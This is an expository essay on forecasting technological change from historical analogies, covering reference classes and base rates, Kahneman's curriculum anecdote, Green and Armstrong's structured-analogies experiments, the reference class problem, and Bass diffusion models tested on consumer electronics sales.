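# Forecasting technological change from history: the limits of analogy and the need for a stated guess

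## What forecasting from history involves

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine, material, technique or process will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread (shortened from the definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Some forecasters build models and some poll experts, but a great many reason from earlier technologies. Someone who expects artificial intelligence to spread as electricity did is doing this, as is a space agency that studies railway land grants to learn how to draw private firms into orbit. Reasoning by analogy is just as common outside technology. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites research that found analogies behind a third of the testimony at the Senate hearing on America's first development aid programme, and other research that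 traced most of the early decisions of the Vietnam War to forecasts by analogy.

Past cases are good evidence on some points, such as how long comparable changes have taken, but they seldom determine a single answer for the next case. The forecaster has to choose the cases, judge how closely the new one resembles them, and then commit to a number.

### The terms

A target is the future event or quantity that a forecaster wants to predict. It has to be something people can check afterwards, such as the number of telecommunications satellites launched between 1998 and 2007, rather than something like "the future of space."

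In a historical analogy, the forecaster infers how the target will turn out from what happened in one or a few past cases. One such analogy is that because land grants and subsidies drew private money into American railroads, similar help will draw private money into rockets. A reference class is a set of past cases that satisfy a stated rule, which the forecaster believes the target also satisfies. An example is every satellite telephone company that raised money from investors in the 1990s. The rule matters because it brings in cases the forecaster might prefer to leave out. The base rate is the share of the class in which a given outcome occurred. If four out of ten such companies went bankrupt, the base rate of bankruptcy is 40 per cent.

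An investor who starts from that 40 per cent when judging the next satellite company is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases. The inside view means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as the company's engineers, order book and launch contracts. According to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, people also use these terms for other contrasts, such as between trusting one's own reasoning and giving weight to other people's conclusions.

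Trend extrapolation extends a measured past series into the future. The standard example is Moore's law, which uses the past rate of improvement in computer processing to predict the future rate. An adoption curve shows how many people or firms have taken up a technology over time. It is often S-shaped. Home telephones, for example, spread slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all once nearly every household that wanted one had one. A complement is a second technology, skill or institution that makes the first more useful. Communications satellites were a complement to cable television in the 1970s. The historian David Whalen, whom NASA (2015) quotes in a study of space commerce, thinks cable could not have grown as dramatically as it did without this cheap way of distributing video.

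A stated guess is a probability or range that the forecaster reaches by judgement after using the historical evidence, and gives with reasons. A panel under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, wrote in 2009 that commercial capsules might restore American access to orbit by 2016. The first such flight with a crew came in 2020. "Might" is compatible with almost any outcome, but if the panel had given a probability for 2016, the miss would have been some evidence of how good its judgement was. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an engineer is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the launches she rates 90 per cent likely to succeed will succeed.

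### A textbook that took eight years

The best-known example of past cases correcting a forecast concerns a school curriculum rather than a technology. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls persuading officials in the Israeli Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

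Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox, visibly embarrassed, said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished. He could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team as slightly below average. The team carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took eight years and was never used. By the time it was finished, Kahneman had long since left and the ministry's enthusiasm had waned.

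Fox's own estimate had been well within the optimistic range. He had known about the other teams but did not connect their record to his forecast until Kahneman asked the question.

The past cases supplied a base rate of failure and a range of durations, and the rest was judgement. Fox had to decide from memory, with no written rule or count, which teams resembled this one and at what stage to compare them. (Kahneman concedes that the survey was not up to scientific standards.) Fox also had to place his own team among the others, and then someone had to turn all of it into a forecast for this book. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), as reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives the forecast that follows from Fox's figures as "an even chance of failure", which is higher than the base rate of 40 per cent. The increase fits Fox's remark that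 the team was slightly below average, but the account doesn't show how to derive it, and another colleague could reasonably have said 45 or 60 per cent.

The eight years fell within the forecast of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke, and little should be made of it. He argues more generally that if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off.

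Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had already offered an explanation, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), for why the inside view fell so short. A project finishes on time only if none of many possible disturbances occurs. Each is unlikely, so the planner ignores it. But if there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the project has only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of escaping them all. People are bad at combining probabilities like this by intuition. The outside view avoids the problem because the durations of past projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong.

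Starting from the outside view does not mean throwing away what one knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for combining the two:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this kind and outcomes. It is 0 when the predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller in 80 per cent of pairs of manuscripts, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. This estimate still depends on judgment, because the publisher has to choose the category, supply the 12,000 and, unless he has kept records, guess ρ. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged that nobody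 had systematically evaluated the procedure. According to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, 1982), most forecasts contain "an irreducible intuitive component".

Some targets have almost no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky gave two examples in 1977, the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and thought that experts would have to rely on the particulars of such cases alone. Sometimes it helps to forecast a different quantity. A forecaster can learn little about the development costs of one technology from those of two dissimilar ones, but may learn quite a lot from the percentages by which those two projects overran their budgets, because over-optimism in planning is common to many kinds of project.

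### Four questions in one

Fox's recollections answered two separate questions. The 40 per cent figure bears on whether a team finishes, and the seven to ten years on when. Kahneman could not use either to estimate how many schools would adopt the book or what it would do for the pupils. A forecast about technology can likewise address whether something will happen, when, how much of it there will be, or how it will affect other things. A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others.

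Commercial spaceflight in the late 1990s is one example. According to NASA, 75 commercial payloads reached orbit in 1997, and launches tripled that year. One estimate at the time was that 1,200 telecommunications satellites would be launched between 1998 and 2007, and several start-ups began designing reusable rockets for the expected market. It was already plain that companies would pay to put satellites in orbit, but it was much harder to say how many they would pay for or when a cheap private rocket would be ready. By 2000 none of the start-ups had an operational launcher, and the failure of the satellite telephone company Iridium that spring made investment even scarcer.

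Of the four questions, history usually helps most with whether and when, because every finished case has an outcome and a date that a forecaster can tabulate. The answer to how much depends heavily on which stretch of the past the forecaster extends. An essay from the Hudson Institute gives the example of a country whose economy has long grown at 2 per cent a year but at 6 per cent for the past decade. Over the next thirty years, the economy would grow to about 1.8 times its current size at the long-run rate and about 5.7 times at the recent rate. Both extrapolations are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on why growth sped up, which the series alone cannot show. Effects on other things are probably the hardest of the four to forecast, because they depend on what else exists when the technology arrives. Satellites, for example, changed American television partly because cable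 companies were ready to use them.

### Where the method came from

People have forecast technological change for more than a century. According to the National Research Council, the modern discipline arguably began in 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. That report drew on the opinions of a group of experts, as did much of the forecasting that followed.

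According to the Hudson essay, Kahn thought the two most basic methods were simpler than that: extrapolating from current trends and using historical examples. The essay also states as fact that journalists and social commentators with simple extrapolations have often out-predicted very skilled scientists and engineers. It names no forecasts in support, so this is better read as an experienced practitioner's opinion than as a finding. In 1977, Kahn and William Brown produced hundred-year projections of activity in space for NASA, with scenarios ranging from pessimistic to optimistic rates of growth. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the business school INSEAD, later proposed almost the same pair of methods in *Forecasting*: extrapolating critical long-term trends and studying the analogy between the industrial and information revolutions.

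By then NASA had already sponsored a serious attempt at analogy. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), whose contributors studied episodes of American railroad history and tried to infer the likely effects of spaceflight from each. The NASA study half a century later described the volume as an outstanding overview of early railroads but found that it failed to offer a compelling analogy with spaceflight. One of the volume's own essayists, Thomas Hughes, had cautioned that space was a completely new arena of activity.

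Joseph Martino, of the University of Dayton, made the comparison more systematic. Martino (1980), in *Technological Forecasting*, still counted trend extrapolation among the "old standbys" in wide use. By 1983 he was proposing that forecasters consider nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, religious and ecological. Comparing two cases against a fixed list like this makes it harder to notice only the resemblances. Mazlish's pair, railroads and spaceflight, look alike on the political dimension, since American governments supported both, but they differ on the economic one. State and local authorities and private investors were putting money into railroads from the 1830s, close to the start of the technology, whereas commercial revenue from space first exceeded government spending in 1996, almost four decades after the first satellite.

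Forecasters have never agreed on where analogy belongs among their methods. The National Research Council classifies it under extrapolation and trend analysis. O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook chapter, sorts the field into five families, but it is unclear which of them includes analogy. Green and Armstrong treat it as a way of organising expert judgement, and in their test it outperformed unaided experts. The outside view has become a professional technique called reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* examines its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

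### The order of the steps

The forecaster first defines the target and chooses past cases, because every later number depends on them. The forecaster then estimates timing from those cases and any measured trend, and considers interactions with other technologies. The effect of satellites on television, for example, depends on how many are up and what they cost by then. Next, the forecaster writes down what the historical evidence leaves open, while still able to tell evidence from opinion. The forecaster then states a guess, with reasons and a date by which anyone can check it. When the date arrives, the forecaster scores the guess against the outcome, and over many guesses learns something about calibration.

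Kahneman's team had its past cases and an estimate of timing within a single meeting. According to Kahneman and Lovallo, the team then quietly stopped discussing the forecast. Neither account includes a revised estimate, so the only estimates that could be checked eight years later were the original ones of 18 to 30 months.

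## Choosing the past cases

When Kahneman asked Seymour Fox about other curriculum teams, Fox had to pick cases from memory on the spot, with no rule for which ones counted. Forecasters with weeks to prepare often do little better. They take the first case that seems to fit, or the most famous one, and much of the forecast depends on that choice.

### How the choice goes wrong

Green and Armstrong recount that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after its officials judged the Welsh oil port of Milford Haven to be the most comparable site and relied on that comparison alone. Stewart and Leschine objected in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

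One spill is as little evidence about a site as none, so the accident does not prove that Eastport was a bad site. The officials were wrong to treat a short record without spills as informative. A port of this kind that has a major spill once in thirty years on average still has about a 70 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without one. The agency would have learned far more from a list of comparable ports, with the years each had operated and the spills each had suffered.

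Green and Armstrong suspect that people in a hurry to forecast find an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop searching. An analogy found this way adds hardly any evidence, because the forecaster would have kept looking if it had not supported the forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* connects the problem to availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily.

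The technologies that come to mind most easily are usually successes. Most people remember the telephone, but few remember the picture phone, which visitors could see at the 1964 World's Fair and which *Is specific technological progress predictable?* lists among the feasible technologies that did not catch on. Even fewer remember Prestel, a database that the British post office opened to telephone users in 1979 and to which anyone could add information for a fee. A reference class of "communication technologies that changed the home" leaves out both, so its base rate of success is 100 per cent by construction. The forecaster has to define the class using only what people could have known at the start. "Communication services that a national telephone company offered to households" would include both failures.

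The picture phone also shows that an obvious likeness can mislead. It resembled the telephone and the television, two of the most successful household devices of the century. But it only added a picture to a call people could already make, whereas the telephone had let them talk at a distance for the first time. To judge whether households would pay for it, a forecaster needed past cases in which a device had added to something people could already do, whatever the device looked like.

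Historians and political scientists have studied the same habits among statesmen. Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam and the comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu behind them. Korea suggested that American troops could keep a southern government in place. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that a Western army could lose. The comparison an official chose therefore largely determined his forecast.

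In *Thinking in Time* (1986), as Green and Armstrong summarise it, Neustadt and May blamed badly chosen and poorly analysed analogies for American officials' mistakes in predicting foreign leaders' decisions. They advised decision makers to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one before drawing any lesson from it. The list of differences is probably more useful, since the similarities are what brought the past case to mind.

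### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong turned advice of this kind into a procedure they call structured analogies. It divides the work between experts, who supply the cases, and an administrator, who runs the exercise. It has five steps:

1. The administrator writes a short and accurate description of the target, with advice from neutral experts or from experts whose biases oppose each other, and if possible lists the outcomes that could occur.
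2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as he or she can, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogy and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the listed outcomes is closest to what happened in the analogy.
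5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a rule. The simplest is to adopt the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

Forecasters who are asked for many cases before being asked how similar they are will find it harder to stop at the first. The last step uses a rule because Green and Armstrong think experts have useful information but process it unreliably when it is complex.

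One of their targets was a hostile bid by one telecommunications company for another. An expert with more than twenty years' experience in conflict management offered three analogies and rated a bank takeover 8 out of 10, commenting "Issue same, industry different". A merger of government agencies got only 4, because the government had ordered it, and a merger of two facilities got 3. The outcome of the bank takeover corresponded to the bid succeeding at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast. Another expert might have given the bank takeover a 5. The procedure records such judgements so that others can question them, but it cannot test them.

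### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where they thought experts might recognise them. They recruited participants mainly through mailing lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting, and asked some to forecast unaided and others to use analogies. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong discarded a response if the expert had correctly identified the conflict.

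| Conflict | What the experts had to forecast | Chance (%) | Unaided experts (%) | Structured analogies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco takeover | How a hostile bid would end | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' protest | How an occupation of a gallery would end | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| 55% pay plan | Whether players would strike, and for how long | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Personal grievance | The result of a meeting with a mediator | 25 | 31 | 36 |
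| Zenith investment | How many plants a manufacturer would commission | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Distribution channel | Whether a supermarket chain would accept a new sales plan | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Water dispute | Whether a country would release water to its neighbour | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses dispute | How pay negotiations would end | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The unaided experts made 106 forecasts and were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than the 28 per cent expected by chance. The 97 forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time and were more accurate than the unaided forecasts on seven of the eight conflicts. On Green and Armstrong's one-sided test, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

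Experts who thought of two or more analogies made forecasts that were 56 per cent accurate, against 38 per cent for those who thought of one. Forecasts based on analogies from the expert's own life, or that of someone close, were 49 per cent accurate, against 37 per cent for those based on other people's accounts. Experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one were 60 per cent accurate, against 39 per cent for the rest. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer, and experts who discussed the problem with colleagues did no better than those who worked alone.

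The experts also gave their own forecasts after listing their analogies, and 42 per cent of these were right. In 22 instances, experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 per cent of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right in 45 per cent of the same cases. This supports using a rule, but the choice of rule mattered a good deal. Green and Armstrong tried four others that drew on all 210 analogies, for instance by adding up the similarity ratings behind each outcome. These were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time, which is about half the first rule's gain over unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong had chosen that first rule before they knew how well it would do, though.

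There are stronger reasons for caution about the 46 per cent. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, which they thought unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. They also moved 44 forecasts from experts who could not think of any analogy into the unaided group. They reasoned that this favoured unaided judgement, since those experts did slightly better than the rest of that group. But it also means that the structured-analogies figure covers only people who had a relevant case to offer. Counting the 44 forecasts with the structured-analogies group lowers its accuracy to about 42 per cent. In the water dispute, which shows the widest gap in the table, all eight "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried to find an analogy and failed. That comparison is therefore between people who knew of a similar case and people who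 did not, and it does not show whether the method works.

The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, so it could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

Conflicts are also easier to match with past cases than technologies are. In a conflict, a few people choose from a short list of possible decisions, usually within months. None of the outcomes in the experiment included a date, which a technology forecaster nearly always needs. Only the Zenith investment depended on a new technology, and the method brought almost no gain in that case.

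### Later tests

Green and Armstrong found little earlier evidence to compare with their own. The most relevant came from a 1994 experiment in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to predict how long a computer assignment would take them. Most were too optimistic, but those who first recalled similar situations were twice as likely to finish ahead of their own estimate. In marketing, one test found that sales forecasts based on past promotions were no more accurate than an expert buyer's.

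The later *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasting methods on two programmes closer to technology, both in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents training in internet safety, with a certificate and a two-month broadband subscription. Twenty experts forecast the results unaided, and twenty used semi-structured analogies, a simpler version in which the experts make the final forecast themselves, without a rule. Another ten took part in a Delphi survey, in which participants forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Five more met over dinner, compared analogies and agreed on a joint forecast.

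| Question | Actual result | Error, unaided (%) | Error, analogies (%) | Error, discussion group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible students who bought a laptop | 87.0% | 11.6 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half of them had joined | 3.5 | 214.3 | 145.7 | 71.4 |
| Share of eligible parents trained | 52.2% | 46.9 | 40.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of eligible parents certified | 31.3% | 56.2 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
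| Share of eligible parents who took broadband | 15.0% | 146.0 | 190.7 | 100.3 |
| Average | | 95.0 | 87.0 | 43.3 |

Analogies reduced the average error by 8.4 per cent, the Delphi survey by 27 per cent and the discussion group by 54.4 per cent. But analogies made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions, including the one about broadband, and their average improvement comes entirely from the question about weeks. Without that question, the average error is 72 per cent with analogies and 65 per cent without. Even on the question about weeks, the more expert participants who used analogies missed by about five weeks on average, while those who did not missed by about two.

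Analogies did not make the experts more realistic about their uncertainty either. Each expert gave a range meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 38 per cent of the time for the unaided experts and 36 per cent for those with analogies.

The discussion group did much better, but it was a single group of five people, all of whom Nikolopoulos and colleagues had classed as highly expert. Its members' individual forecasts, made before they talked, already beat the average of the twenty experts with analogies on every question. Discussion then improved the forecasts on four of the five questions. The group also had three or four cases per programme to choose from, while experts working alone had recalled about one each. Pooling may well explain the group's success, but with only one group we cannot separate its effect from that of picking good people.

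Tests with less expert participants have given weaker results. Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, ran a small pilot and found no statistical evidence that either semi-structured analogies or unaided judgement was better. They thought their participants, who had middling expertise, had trouble recalling suitable cases. In a series of experiments for a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2011) found that structured analogies did beat unaided judgement and that experts were considerably more accurate than non-experts. But the number of analogies a person recalled seemed to make no difference, which conflicts with one of Green and Armstrong's most striking results.

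The target closest to a technology forecast is a space mission. Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022), in *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised account of a European probe to another planet and asked what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose among five bands, so a random guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right. Of the students working unaided, 22.6 per cent picked the correct band, compared with 27.3 per cent of those using semi-structured analogies and 57.1 per cent of the discussion groups.

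The rise from 22.6 to 27.3 per cent amounts to about two students. The groups' result is harder to dismiss, although 57.1 per cent could represent four correct answers out of seven. The same students took part in all three stages over about a week. They had five minutes for the first forecast, fifteen for the second and a long meeting with internet access for the third. By then they had thought about the mission twice and could look up similar ones, so Litsiou and colleagues cannot attribute the improvement to analogies alone.

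Litsiou and colleagues also cite a more favourable summary by Armstrong and Green (2018), in which structured analogies cut forecast error by an average of 40 per cent across ten comparisons from three studies. That is roughly twice the reduction in the original experiment and nearly five times the reduction for the laptop and broadband programmes. Structured analogies probably improve forecasts modestly, and finding people with first-hand knowledge of the relevant cases probably improves them more.

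### Comparing one technology with another

None of these experiments asked people to use the history of an older technology to predict how a new one would spread over decades. Schnaars (2009), in *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, examined two of the longest-running twentieth-century examples of such forecasting and concluded that, in these cases at least, the analogy misdirected forecasters more than it helped them gauge future demand.

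Two cases are too few to estimate how often analogies fail, particularly since Schnaars picked these two because they lasted so long. When an analogy predicts well, what it predicted soon arrives and is no longer a forecast, so the analogies that forecasters still repeat decades later may include an unusual number of failures. Even so, the persistence of these two suggests that people don't readily give up an appealing comparison when demand doesn't develop as it predicted.

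*Technology forecasting by analogy-based on social network analysis* tries to make the choice of an older technology to compare with autonomous vehicles less subjective. It examines the network of patents around each of three candidates, using measures such as the average number of links per patent and the network's density, which is the share of all possible links that exist, and then selects the best match. The calculation is repeatable, but somebody had already judged the three candidates similar. Two technologies whose patents connect in similar ways may also appeal to very different buyers, so a forecaster interested in adoption would want evidence that similar patent networks predict similar adoption.

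Long-range forecasts often rest on a single comparison, such as the one Makridakis draws between the industrial and information revolutions. One case can suggest what to look for, but forecasters can't get a base rate from it or tell which of its features were accidents.

### Rival reference classes

A forecast based on a larger set of cases does not depend on any one of them, but the forecaster has to choose a rule for which cases to include, and the technology being forecast will fit many rules. Someone forecasting the picture phone in 1964 could have counted additions to the telephone service, household devices with screens, or inventions that companies had shown at world's fairs. Each class would probably have had a different base rate of success. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an argument, each side can keep proposing whichever class suits it.

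Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks that loose language has made this worse. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for a suspected bias, and the feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of the uses he hears involve a reference class.

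Researchers have evidence that reference class forecasting corrects certain errors. Kokotajlo's main complaint is that when somebody says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" and means only that it sounds like science fiction, listeners may trust the remark as if that evidence supported it. He would have people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using. He counts analogy as a separate method with lower standards than reference class forecasting, because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. He also rejects the idea that the outside view is especially important for a target without precedent. The method works best where there is plenty of experience with similar events, and nobody has yet seen an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, take off.

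Reviewers of the post accepted some of this. One agreed that people should say what they mean but thought a permanent ban far too strong, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes giving up those words. Another kept using the terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger version, though he called the moderate one sensible. Their disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Kokotajlo says he loves reference classes, and he objects to calling other methods by that name.

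A more serious objection is that the freedom to choose a reference class makes the whole approach arbitrary. But people in forecasting tournaments face the same choice. Someone estimating the chance of a coup in a given country, for example, can count past coups there, in the region, or in states with similar governments, and has only intuition to decide which count matters most. Forecasters who use reference classes still don't seem to do badly in tournaments, which suggests that the problem isn't fatal.

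Some evidence supports the reply. The Good Judgment Project, a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on mostly geopolitical questions, trained some volunteers to consider several reference classes for each question. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate each year than untrained ones. The training also covered averaging predictions, extrapolating over time and avoiding overconfidence, so how much of the gain came from reference classes is unknown.

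That training did not include forecasting by analogy. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, ran a smaller tournament with 314 registered experts and tested twenty extra minutes of instruction in structured methods. They found preliminary evidence that the instruction increased the number of exceptionally good forecasters, though they acknowledge that people do not always use what they are taught.

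The reply works less well for technology over several decades. Tournament questions resolve within months, so a forecaster who keeps choosing bad reference classes finds out and can choose differently. Someone forecasting the state of an industry in 2060 doesn't get that feedback, and may have many more plausible classes to choose from.

Forecasters can use reference classes for an unprecedented event by looking at past uses of the same argument. Some people have argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached an insect's processing power, and that human-level intelligence should therefore arrive along with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec had already said in 1988 that both insect milestones had just been passed, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom dated them to the 1970s. These dates can't all be right, which is a reason to put less weight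 on the latest judgement, though it doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive.

For most targets, the practical course is to write down two or three rules for choosing past cases before counting any outcomes, include the failures that fit each rule, and work out a base rate for the class it defines. If one class has a base rate of 15 per cent and another 50 per cent, the forecaster should keep both figures, because the gap between them is part of the forecast's uncertainty.

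## Estimating timing from adoption curves and trends

A base rate from well-chosen cases helps a forecaster estimate whether a technology will catch on. To estimate when, the forecaster also needs a method for projecting change over time, and two are common. One is to borrow an adoption curve, assuming the new technology will spread about as quickly as one or more earlier ones did. The other is to extend a trend in the technology's own record, such as its price. A company can borrow a curve before it has sold anything, but extending a trend requires at least a few years of data.

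### The Bass model

Forecasters who borrow a curve very often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass divided buyers into innovators, who make up their own minds, and imitators, who are likelier to buy once others have. If Y is the number of people who have adopted by time t, the rate of new adoption is

dY/dt = (p + qY/m)(m − Y)

The size of the market, m, is the number of people who will ever adopt, so m − Y is the number of them who have not yet adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is roughly the chance that one of these people will adopt in a given year without influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the chance of adopting rises as more people adopt. When half the market has adopted, the yearly chance for each of the rest is p + q/2.

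At launch, only p matters. As more people adopt, the first bracket grows and the second shrinks, so new adoption rises, peaks and falls, and the running total traces an S. If q is larger than p, the peak comes at

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

Two invented products show what the formula does. The last row averages their coefficients.

| | p | q | Years to peak | New adopters at the peak (% of market per year) | Years until 90% have adopted |
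|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.01 | 0.30 | 11.0 | 8 | 18.2 |
| Product B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 16 | 9.1 |
| Average of A and B | 0.015 | 0.45 | 7.3 | 12 | 12.1 |

Both of B's coefficients are twice A's, so its curve has the same shape but runs twice as fast. Someone who thinks a new product resembles both might average the coefficients and expect a peak after 7.3 years, or average the two peak dates and expect it after 8.2. Errors in q usually matter more than errors in p. Doubling only A's q moves its peak from 11 years to 6.7, while doubling only its p moves it to 8.5.

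The formula gives a date for any product, even one that nobody will buy, so it can't be used to predict whether a product will succeed. According to the teaching note *The Bass Model*, it is meant for first purchases of a product with no close competitors. It doesn't cover replacements or additional units for the same household, although sales figures usually include them.

### Guessing by analogy

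Before launch there are no sales from which to estimate p and q. Even after launch, *Product Adoption and Diffusion* warns, the estimates become stable only once the data include the take-off and the slowdown, the two events the forecaster wanted to predict. This makes it appealing to borrow estimates from an older product whose whole curve is on record.

In 1992, Frank Bass and his collaborators had to forecast subscriptions to an American satellite television service that did not yet exist. As Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) recount in *DIRECTV*, they based their model's coefficients partly on a survey of potential customers' intentions and partly on "guessing by analogy". According to Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, managers had to judge whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television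 sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s. They chose cable. Like cable, satellite television was a monthly service offering more channels, but it also required new equipment in the home, as colour television had.

Bass and colleagues judged the forecast "quite good" when they compared it with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. That comparison covers one product and five yearly figures, and the forecasters made it themselves. The forecast also drew on the survey, so to credit the analogy we would need to know how far off the forecast would have been with the colour television curve.

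Some forecasters have taken their starting values from surveys. In 1980, according to *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders about solar batteries and used their answers to choose its initial p and q. The department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for users to recommend it to each other, and postponed a wide introduction. The delay may have been sensible, but it meant that nobody could find out how the batteries would have sold.

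Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household durables that took longer to get from development to market had a lower p and a later peak. Including this incubation time significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

### A test on consumer electronics

Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test of borrowed curves, using an American trade association's sales records for 97 electronic goods. Their possible analogies were 23 products launched before 1995, including camcorders, fax machines and cordless telephones. Their targets were 21 products launched later, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They estimated p and q for each older product using only sales up to 1995, then used those values to forecast the newer products' annual sales, 210 yearly figures in all. The error in the table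 is the average yearly miss as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

| Source of p and q | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| The target's own sales, in hindsight | 13.7 |
| Best single older product, in hindsight | 30.1 |
| All 23 older products, averaged | 53.3 |
| Five most similar older products, averaged | 53.4 |
| Regression on product attributes | 53.8 |
| Three most similar older products, averaged | 59.4 |
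| Most similar older product | 64.9 |
| Published averages, first set | 69.0 |
| One older product at random | 69.3 |
| Published averages, second set | 103.1 |

When Goodwin and colleagues forecast a product's sales from a random older product, the error was 69 per cent. Choosing the most similar product instead reduced it to 65 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. They measured similarity carefully, using 13 attributes that included portability, the threat of a substitute and how many days someone on an average income would have to work to buy the product. For DVD players, the most similar product gave a worse forecast than a random one, with an error of 113 per cent compared with an average of 51 per cent. Averaging the five most similar products reduced the error to 16 per cent.

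Across all the targets, averaging five products reduced the error to about 53 per cent. When Goodwin and colleagues picked the older products at random, accuracy improved as they added more, but most of the gain came by the fifth or sixth. They found no strong evidence that five similar products did better than five random ones, so most of the benefit probably came from averaging. The database did contain good matches, since the best single product for each target would have missed by only 30 per cent, but they were hard to recognise in advance.

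In Green and Armstrong's experiment on conflicts, by contrast, adopting the outcome of the most similar analogy beat every rule that combined several analogies. But their experts chose among a few separate outcomes and had often lived through the cases they named. A sales forecast is a number, so averaging cancels some of the error when one borrowed curve is too fast and another too slow.

Looking within the same industry may not help much either. Goodwin and colleagues also analysed published coefficients for 54 products in five groups, from agricultural equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference between the groups. They could have missed a modest difference because each group had so few products, but a forecaster should not assume that older gadgets are the right comparison for a new one.

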